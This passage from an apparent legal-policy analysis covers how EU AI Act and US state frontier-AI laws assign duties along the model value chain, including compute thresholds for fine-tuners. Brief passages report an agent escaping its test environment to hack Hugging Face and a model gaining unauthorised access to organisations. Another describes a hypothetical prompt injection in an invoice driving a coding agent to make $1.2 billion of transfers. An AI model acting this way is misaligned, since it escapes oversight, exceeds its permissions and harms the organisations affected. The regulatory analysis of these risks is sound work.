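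A firm can also become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the purpose of a product that was not high-risk before. If the Lyon firm had built its tool on a finished general-purpose assistant, using the assistant to filter applicants would make the firm a provider, even though it had changed nothing in the underlying technology. The same could happen to an employer. Schnurr considers a company that licenses an assistant for all its staff, some of whom use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills. It is unclear whether the company has then changed the assistant's purpose. A low threshold for what counts as a change of purpose would turn a great many employers into providers, most of them without knowing it. Agents complicate this further, because an agent with access to a company's systems might begin sorting applicants as part of a broader task, without anyone having decided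 to use it for recruitment.

### What the firms in the chain owe each other

The Lyon firm needs its suppliers' help to document its tool properly, and the 2026 amendments strengthen its claim to that help. In March, parliamentary officials agreed to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches, according to *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Both changes are in the final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 25(4) now names AI models among the inputs whose suppliers must sign a written agreement with the maker of a high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the maker needs to comply. A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

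Under Article 25(2), when one firm takes over another's role as provider of a system, the original provider must share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) has no such exemption, and Schnurr finds it unclear whether a supplier that has opted out under Article 25(2) still owes help under Article 25(4). A developer with a standard clause against high-risk use would argue that it owes no such help.

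Schnurr finds no direct duty requiring a firm that modifies a system to tell the original provider, and doubts that a provider with thousands of API customers could monitor what they all build. The developer may therefore owe help to a firm whose product it doesn't know about, so in practice the Lyon firm will have to ask for that help.

### Placing a model on the market

A developer's duties begin when it places the model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time as part of a commercial activity, free or paid. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, lists ways this can happen, including through an API, a cloud service, a public repository, a copy on a customer's own servers, and a chatbot or mobile app. Using a model internally can also count if that use is essential to a service for others.

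Only the first supply of a model in the EU counts as placing it on the market. If Anthropic already sells a Claude model to European customers through its own API, AWS does not place it on the market again by adding it to Bedrock. Even if the model reached Europe through Bedrock first, Anthropic would most likely be the provider, since it developed the model and sells it under its own name. Under the guidelines, a developer that uploads its weights to a repository run by another firm likewise remains the provider.

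Duties are harder to assign when both firms are outside the EU. An Asian developer might supply a model to a Californian company, which builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. The developer normally counts as the model's provider, even though it never dealt with a European customer. But if the developer has clearly excluded use of the model in the EU, the Californian company becomes the provider of both the model and its own product.

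The exclusion rule ensures that some firm is responsible for every model on the European market, but that firm may be badly placed to meet the duties. The Californian company would have to describe a training process it did not run and summarise data it may never have seen. If the model carries systemic risk, the company would also have to carry out the evaluations and security measures. It could do some of this itself but would need the developer's help with the rest, and a developer that excluded Europe to avoid these duties has little reason to help. It would be sensible for the Californian company to read the licence first and, if it finds an exclusion, keep the model out of its European product.

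### Developers with no EU presence

Under Article 2, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are established. A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering its model there. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement and from both sets of documentation, but not from the copyright duties. The exemption does not apply if the provider charges for the model or the model carries systemic risk.

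Publishing weights on a public site can therefore make a firm such as Moonshot a provider in the EU even if it has no office, staff or assets there. The Commission can fine such a firm but may struggle to collect the money. It can also tell the firm to withdraw the model, though this does little about weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

GitHub and Microsoft could in practice switch off the Kimi model they host for European users. But the Commission's powers over models apply to providers, and hosting Kimi does not make Microsoft its provider. The Act handles imported AI systems better, because a European importer of a high-risk system must check that the foreign provider has completed its conformity assessment and documentation, while no firm has to do this for an imported model.

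### The Code of Practice

A provider can show that it meets Articles 53 and 55 by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Under its Safety and Security chapter, providers of models with systemic risk commit to writing a safety framework, evaluating each model against it, and sending the AI Office a report on the model before release.

The chapter requires signatories to obtain little from downstream firms. A signatory must keep gathering information about its model's capabilities and effects after release, and must monitor the model inside its own products. For monitoring the model in other firms' products, the chapter lists possible methods, such as user feedback, reporting channels, incident forms, and records of breaches of the model's use restrictions. It also encourages signatories to tell modifiers and deployers where they can report incidents.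 It does not require signatories to include a right to usage data in their contracts, and it binds downstream firms only if they have signed for models of their own.

According to the European Commission, most providers of the most advanced models have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The list it published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Moonshot was not on the list. A provider that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

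### Dates and enforcement

According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, just before the high-risk rules were due to start. Lawmakers postponed those rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They did not change the timetable for models.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on providers of newly released general-purpose models |
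| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; most transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content |
| August 2, 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, including Articles 25 and 26 |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

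The Lyon firm and the Milan retailer thus have another year, and possibly longer, before most of their duties begin. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the new rules until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. How much this exemption helps the Lyon firm may depend on the developer, since replacing a retired model with its successor could well count as a significant change.

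According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. More than thirty providers received requests, some about safety and others about copyright, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The article notes that the letters went to firms that develop or market models, and that companies building on those models had tended to dismiss them as OpenAI's concern.

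Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office questioned both companies after two incidents over the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. A developer may find the question about monitoring hard to answer when its model runs on a distributor's servers.

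Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One possible argument against applying it is that it exempts testing before release, except testing in real-world conditions. But the Commission's guidelines count a model's life from its first large training run, and the duty to assess systemic risk covers that whole life.

A Commission spokesman said on September 11 that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Reported enforcement so far consists of questions and warnings, and the AI Office has few people to take it further. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least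 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

National authorities, which will supervise the Lyon firm and the Milan retailer, are further behind. By March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of the contact point they were supposed to set up by August 2025, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The report also describes a new channel for downstream providers to complain to the AI Office about a model provider's documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity. The Lyon firm could use it now if the developer withheld the documents that Article 53 requires.

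The 2026 amendments also transfer some systems from national authorities to the AI Office, which now supervises most systems whose maker provides the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider. Under this rule, the AI Office supervises ChatGPT, while a national authority normally supervises a European firm's product built on the same GPT model. GitHub Copilot could fall under both because it uses a mix of models.

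### A chain with a cloud company in the middle

The Act's roles suit a chain in which a developer supplies a model to a firm, which builds a product and sells it to a user. Many real chains are more complicated. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a firm that gets its model through a cloud company, perhaps fine-tunes it there, and adds data from another supplier. The firm has a contract with the cloud company but may have none with the developer, whose information it needs. An agent may also combine several models and call on outside services, such as a search engine, while it runs. The search company may not know that it has become part of a high-risk system, and probably doesn't expect to be asked for a written agreement.

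The Act's most important omission is cloud companies. The think tank CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) describes them as influential intermediaries "that the Act barely contemplates", although they could be pivotal for monitoring risk and sharing information. The Act's distributor role covers firms that resell AI systems, not those that sell access to models. AWS carries out storage and review for the Fable models under its own policies and its agreement with Anthropic. For an ordinary coding agent, the Act's duties on models and high-risk systems do not require this.

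The Commission concentrates duties on developers because one model can end up in many products, which gives its provider a particular responsibility to explain what the model can do and where it fails. Sparing most downstream firms these duties also lets them build on existing models without paying for a full compliance programme. The one-third test spares most modifiers for the same reason.

These are good reasons to spare the Lyon firm, but they are much weaker for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have large compliance departments and already run the logs and filters a monitoring duty would require. A journal article, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, bases its analysis of the Act on the principles of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Under any of these principles, a large cloud company would be a strong candidate for some duties of its own.

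Schnurr is more cautious about adding burdens. If suppliers find the duty to share information excessive or too uncertain, they may stop selling to high-risk customers, and useful products in areas such as medicine may never appear. It is a fair worry, though Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or gave input to the series in which the paper appeared, and some of them would bear the cost of stricter duties. (CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for its contents.)

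The Commission can settle part of this without new legislation. The amended Act calls for guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, and the AI Office may recommend model contract terms for suppliers to high-risk systems. Those terms could require a cloud company to pass the developer's information on to a customer such as the Lyon firm. But they would be voluntary, and they would not cover a bank's coding agent, because Article 25(4) applies only to high-risk systems. Giving cloud companies a general duty to monitor the models they host would require another amendment.

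## How US state laws place duties on the firm that trained the model

The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois place almost all their duties on the firm that trained the model, whereas the EU AI Act also gives some duties to firms that build on or use another firm's model. Under California's law, a start-up that trains a large enough model has several duties, but a company with $100 billion in revenue that only deploys other firms' models has none. The New York and Illinois laws each have a clause that might extend duties beyond the firm that trained the model.

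### Who counts as a frontier developer

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full statute, whose scope depends on three definitions.

A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting any later training by the developer. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A "frontier developer" is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

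Revenue therefore matters only once a firm has trained a frontier model. The statute does not cover every company above the revenue line that "trains, fine-tunes, or deploys" a frontier model, although Glassman describes it that way in *California's SB 53*. Under the statute, a firm deploys a frontier model when it lets an outside party use, change or copy it, or build it into other software. AWS does this when it sells access to a Claude model above the threshold. But the definition only determines when a frontier developer has to act, and selling access does not make AWS a frontier developer.

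### What the developer owes

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from its models or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

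A large frontier developer must also publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights. The developer must review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Its transparency reports must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

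The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers also have duties but face no civil penalty for violating them. Their employees can still sue over retaliation.

These duties cover little of what happens in other firms' products. Giving GitHub a model to combine with GitHub's software counts as deployment, so a large developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and mitigations before it provides the model. But the ten subjects a framework must cover don't include monitoring the model once another firm runs it. If Anthropic had put its old clause on third-party environments into the framework it uses to comply with SB 53, California could have enforced the clause, though Anthropic could still have deleted it as long as it published the change and gave a reason.

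Microsoft has promised to screen other firms' models after heavy fine-tuning. California could arguably enforce that promise under SB 53, which penalises a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", assuming Microsoft is such a developer. Since a company that makes no promise about other firms' models can't breach one, the law gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks narrow.

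### Three firms that deploy a model

Suppose a cloud company sells access to Claude and has also trained its own frontier model, which makes it a large frontier developer. Most of the duties this brings concern "its" frontier models, and the most natural reading of that word excludes Claude. The transparency report requirement is less clear, because it applies when a frontier developer deploys "a new frontier model", whoever trained it. Read literally, it would require the cloud company to report on Claude if the company began selling access on the day of release.

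That reading is probably wrong, because the report has to summarise assessments made under the company's own framework, which need not cover Claude. Corporate structure may also matter, because SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue together but has no equivalent rule for training. If one subsidiary trains models and another sells access to them, the seller may not be a frontier developer.

A software firm that only calls an API has no duties under these laws because it has not trained a model. This holds however many users it has and whatever tools it connects to the model. The same is true of a bank whose programmers use Claude to write and run code. Anthropic has to assess the catastrophic risk from using Claude internally, but the bank does not, even if it uses Claude for the same work.

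A firm that runs another company's frontier model on its own servers has no duties either. This result is harder to defend, because the firm may be the only one that can see how people use the model. SB 53 does not require the firm to take security measures, even if it holds closed weights that a thief would want. The developer must still report incidents but may not hear of them.

If the model took less than 10^26 operations to train, neither firm has any duty. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below this threshold, although US government testing had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 53 would not apply to DeepSeek or to a company that hosted such a model for thousands of customers.

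### Harm from bad integration

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk. This means a material and foreseeable risk that the way a frontier developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model would "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

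The definition leaves out harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". For example, a bank might connect a coding agent to its payment system and remove employee approval for large transfers. An attacker then hides instructions in an invoice, the agent follows them, and the bank loses $1.2 billion. The exclusion probably does not apply, because the model made the transfers, even though the bank's integration was careless. The exclusion would apply if the model had produced a correct list of payments and a bug in the bank's software had sent the money to the wrong accounts.

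So the exclusion does not excuse the developer every time a customer integrates a model badly. It also changes little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution. Where the exclusion does apply, it does not shift the developer's duty to anyone else. In the first case, the developer must report the incident once it discovers it, while the bank owes the state no report under SB 53. In the second, neither has to report. The statute does not define "materially contribute", so cases in between are hard to decide, such as a slightly wrong output that careful software would have caught. Most bad integrations will never raise the question, because they cause far less than $1 billion in damage.

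### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original, stricter version banned deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and set penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The amended text, published by the New York State Legislature, copies California's definitions almost word for word. Before the amendment, the Act did not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, and that is still broadly true.

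The doubtful clause sets the penalty for not filing a disclosure statement. A large frontier developer must file the statement, which gives its owners and contacts, before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. But the clause penalizes "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" there without a current filing, and the Act never defines that term. Read literally, the clause could make AWS owe $1,000 a day for hosting a model whose developer had not filed. A bank that ran the model on its own servers in Manhattan could owe the same.

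The narrower reading is better because the penalty is for lacking a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. A cautious deploying firm can still check the list of filers that the state will publish. The penalty would total $365,000 over a full year, which matters little to AWS but could hurt a small hosting company.

New York's RAISE Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, but it places no safety duty on that other person. The governor's terms for signing included a sentence that would have let a developer's incident report describe the limits of what the developer knew when an unaffiliated third party had modified the model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text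 does not contain that sentence.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, and was the first state to require an independent annual audit of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must get access to all the materials it reasonably needs. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. But the audit covers only the developer's compliance, and the law gives the auditor no right to a distributor's logs. An auditor checking a promise about Claude on Bedrock would therefore depend on what Anthropic could get from Amazon. The Illinois law also has the "any person" penalty, with the same ambiguity.

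| Law | When the duties start | Maximum civil penalty | Main additions to California's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Disclosure statement every two years; faster incident reports |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | January 1, 2027 for the disclosure statement; January 1, 2028 for the framework and audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Annual audit; annual disclosure statement; faster incident reports |

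Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models nationwide, including in those states. If so, that standard does not cover deploying firms.

### What SB 1047 would have required

California's legislature passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have required developers to assess their models' risks and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, subject to outside audits. It would also have prohibited releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones,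 according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against misuse by other people. Anthropic could not lawfully have released Claude if criminals were likely to use it through AWS to build weapons and Anthropic's safeguards could not reduce that risk to a reasonable level. SB 53 requires Anthropic to describe how it handles the risk and to follow that description, but it does not set a level of risk above which release is unlawful.

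SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. (The final text limited the requirement to copies that the developer controlled.)

Newsom agreed that the state needed safety rules but objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He convened a group of experts, who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which SB 53 followed.

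### Federal measures

No federal statute imposes comparable duties on developers or deploying firms. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The results will determine the capability threshold for a "covered frontier model".

Participation is voluntary. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. A cloud company might become a trusted partner, which would give it early access but apparently no duty to test anything.

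The federal government could also weaken the state laws. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act, following a White House order aimed at curbing such laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, developers' frameworks would become voluntary again in California. Little would change for deploying firms, because they have few duties now.

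### Should the laws cover deploying firms?

Legislators chose to leave deploying firms out of the frontier laws, though they know how to write duties for both developers and deployers. Colorado, for example, passed a law requiring both to prevent algorithmic discrimination by high-risk AI systems (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). xAI has since sued over the law, and the Justice Department has joined the case.

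California could also revisit this choice. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. The report explains that SB 53 relies on frontier companies because they hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management and then checks their claims. A state office can also check a handful of developers far more easily than thousands of software firms.

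The present definition is also easy to apply, because a company knows whether it has trained a model, while a distributor may not know how much computation went into a model it hosts. A narrow law was easier to pass, too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the strictest state proposals on frontier models failed while more moderate ones passed. A bill that also covered banks and software firms would have drawn more opposition.

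California's legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That goal doesn't justify excluding Amazon and Microsoft as distributors, because the law could apply its $500 million revenue test to distributors too.

The better objection to placing duties only on the developer is that when a model runs on another firm's servers, much of the information about a serious incident is in that firm's logs, and a state that questions only the developer may never obtain it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce more evidence about AI risks for future policy, and they want California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They note that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent.

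This supports a limited duty on large distributors to report serious incidents and to publish which of the developer's safeguards they keep. The argument from expertise has little force against such a duty, because AWS would not need biologists to describe its own filters.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update SB 53's three definitions. The statute directs the department to focus on frontier models and developers, and only the legislature can change the law. A new bill, the Assure Act, would extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). The bill would place duties on deploying firms only if the added companies include some that have never trained a frontier model.

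## When further training turns a deploying firm into a developer

A modifier trains another firm's model further before deploying it, and the EU and US laws place most of their duties on firms that train models. The European Commission generally treats a modifier as a provider, with duties of its own, if it used more than a third as much training computation as the original developer. California instead adds the two amounts together to decide whether the modified model is a frontier model. By rough estimates, Cursor far exceeded the EU threshold when it built Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but the combined computation was too low to make Composer 2 a frontier model in California.

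### The one-third test

The EU AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Its rule on substantial modification covers only high-risk systems. For models, only recital 109, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, addresses modification, and it limits a provider's duties after a modification to the modification itself. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg consider whether the recital concerns only developers that modify their own models or means that anyone who modifies a model may become its provider.

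They prefer the second reading for three reasons. The original developer often doesn't know that another firm has fine-tuned its model. The recital refers to duties along the value chain, which would make little sense if it concerned only one firm. And under the first reading, a firm could use hate speech to fine-tune a model with systemic risk, and nobody would have to assess the much riskier chatbot that resulted.

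The European Commission also adopted the second reading, but narrowed it. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification took more than a third as much compute as training the original model. Microsoft uses the same fraction to decide when to screen another firm's model.

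It is less clear whether a smaller modification can also count. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats significant change as the core test and the one-third threshold as a rule of thumb, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that compute is not the only possible trigger. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed one-third. The guidelines are more detailed and support the law firms' reading. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ is binding, though, and a modifier that stayed below the threshold could reasonably cite the FAQ in its defence.

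The modifier may not know how much compute the original developer used. If it also cannot estimate the figure, the guidelines provide two substitutes:

- If the original model has systemic risk, the line is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
- For any other general-purpose model, the line is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

The second substitute can be very strict. Suppose a developer used just under 10^25 FLOP and published nothing that would let others estimate that figure. One-third of the true figure would be about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but a modifier would have to use a threshold a hundred times lower. A customer whose further training fell between the two thresholds would become a provider only because the developer hadn't disclosed its compute.

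The firm that arranges the training is not always the modifier. The Commission considers who controls the weights an important factor, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API. If Microsoft fine-tuned the OpenAI model behind Raptor mini on its own servers, Microsoft is probably the modifier. If Microsoft only sent training examples to OpenAI, which kept the weights, OpenAI might count as having modified its own model.

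### A small fine-tune

Most fine-tuning comes nowhere near the line. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on its own code, and the original developer used just over 10^25 FLOP. The Commission suggests a standard approximation for language models that use all their parameters on every token, a token being a word or part of one:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

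If the bank trains on 100 million tokens, it uses 6 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 0.0006% of the original compute. To reach the one-third threshold, it would need about 5.6 trillion tokens, some 56,000 times as many, and few banks have close to that much text.

The hardware would be a barrier too. In one worked example, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, peaks at 989 trillion operations a second and that training achieves half of that. At that rate, the bank would need about 1.9 million chip-hours to reach the threshold, or 1,000 chips running for about eleven weeks.

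A firm could also retrain a model many times, each time using less than a third of the original compute. Orrick says the guidelines do not settle whether successive modifications by one firm add up, but points to their emphasis on a model's whole life cycle and on cumulative compute. That emphasis favours counting the modifications together. Otherwise, a firm could avoid the rule by dividing one large training run into several smaller ones. The answer is less clear when three different firms each add a fifth of the original compute, since none of them reaches a third alone.

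### What the new provider owes

When a modifier becomes a provider, its technical documentation for the AI Office and downstream providers has to cover only the modification. Its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data it used for that modification. If the modifier is based outside the EU, it must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU.

The duties are much heavier if the original model had systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. The notification is due within two weeks of the modifier meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The modifier may learn this before training ends, since it has to reserve computing capacity in advance. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain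 the estimate, which may be off by up to 30%.

The limit to "the modification" seems to apply only to the documentation and copyright duties. The guidelines set no similar limit for Article 55, and it is hard to see how one would work. A modifier cannot test only its own changes for weapons risks, because the model may have acquired dangerous knowledge in its original training but output it only after fine-tuning.

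The new provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats a well-protected model as still posing the risk. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

### Who answers for a model below the line

Below the threshold, the original developer remains the provider of the original model, and the modifier normally does not become the provider of the modified model. The modifier may still be the provider of an AI system built on the modified model, and must then meet the Act's requirements for that system. For an ordinary coding agent, these are little more than transparency and staff training.

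The original developer's responsibility for the modified version is uncertain. The Commission justifies the one-third line partly by arguing that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk. This implies that a developer with a systemic-risk model should foresee some smaller modifications and include them in its assessment. If Anthropic let customers fine-tune Claude, for instance, it would presumably have to assess whether fine-tuning could remove the model's refusals, but it would not have to test each customer's version. An open-weight developer usually cannot test modified versions, because it never sees them.

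The bank in the example therefore does not have to tell the Commission about its fine-tune, document it as a model provider or check whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. The developer may have assessed the risk of such fine-tuning in general, but nobody has a clear duty to test the model that the bank's programmers use.

### Composer 2 and Composer 2.5

Cursor's case is very different from the bank's. If about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5, as Cursor's vice president said, then Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as Kimi K2.5's, or about nine times the one-third line. This holds however much compute Kimi K2.5 took.

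The tests at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP require an estimate of the base model's training compute. Kimi K2.5 uses only about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, so the estimate should count only those. Counting all trillion would make it more than thirty times as large. According to Moonshot's published figures, it trained the earlier Kimi K2 on about 15.5 trillion tokens, then trained it on about 15 trillion more to make K2.5. The base compute is therefore roughly 6 × 32 billion × 30.5 trillion, or 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

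Cursor's own training reportedly made up about 85% of the total training compute for the successor, Composer 2.5. The table assumes that Cursor started from the same base model, and all the FLOP figures are estimates.

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's compute | 5.9 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| Cursor's own training | 1.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Cursor's training as a multiple of the base | 3 | 5.7 |
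| Cursor's training as a multiple of the one-third line | 9 | 17 |
| Total compute | 2.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Above the EU's 10^25 threshold? | Yes | Yes |
| Above California's 10^26 threshold? | No | No |

The total includes Moonshot's share because the Commission counts the compute behind any weights that a firm builds on. On this estimate, Kimi K2.5 falls below 10^25 FLOP and Composer 2 exceeds it, so the EU would presume systemic risk only for Composer 2. If Cursor is the provider of Composer 2, it owes the Article 55 duties even though Moonshot may not.

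If Moonshot's licence for K2.5 qualifies as free and open-source and the model has no systemic risk, Moonshot is exempt from supplying technical documentation. Cursor would then have to evaluate the model without a legal right to learn how Moonshot trained and tested it.

These estimates could be wrong. If the quarter referred only to the first 15.5 trillion tokens, Composer 2's total would fall to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still above the threshold but by less than the permitted margin of error. Cursor may also have counted compute differently from the Commission. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes to attempting tasks and only some to updating the weights. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", and it is debatable whether the attempts qualify. Even so, about 89% of Cursor's training compute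 for Composer 2 would have to be excluded before the model fell below the one-third line, and 94% for Composer 2.5.

The conclusion that Cursor crossed the line is therefore fairly secure if the vice president's statement is accurate. It is less certain that Composer 2 has systemic risk, because Cursor could argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission would consider how far the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A total of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP is unremarkable for a frontier model by late 2026.

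No authority appears to have ruled publicly on Cursor's status. Mätzler infers from the AI Office's first information requests that the office expects firms to have already checked whether they meet the criteria for general-purpose models and systemic risk. Cursor would then be expected to have done an internal calculation much like this one, but with better data.

### Is a coding model general-purpose?

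Cursor would have none of these duties if Composer 2 were not a general-purpose model. Composer 2 meets the Commission's indicative test, since it took far more than 10^23 FLOP to train and the guidelines count code as text. But a model that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks is exempt, however much compute its training used.

The Commission's examples of narrow models include models that transcribe speech, sharpen images, play chess or forecast the weather, but not models that write code. According to Hacker and Holweg, its preliminary approach in spring 2025 treated a model that could only write code as narrow. The final guidelines do not explain why the Commission dropped this example, but the omission weakens any argument Cursor might base on the earlier approach.

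Hacker and Holweg reject the earlier view that coding models are narrow. Code runs trading systems, medical devices and power grids, so they argue that a model that can write all of it performs many tasks in many fields. They would call a coding model narrow only if it did something such as correcting syntax or completing lines in one set language and domain. They also argue that a single developer can build in safeguards more cheaply than a thousand downstream firms can.

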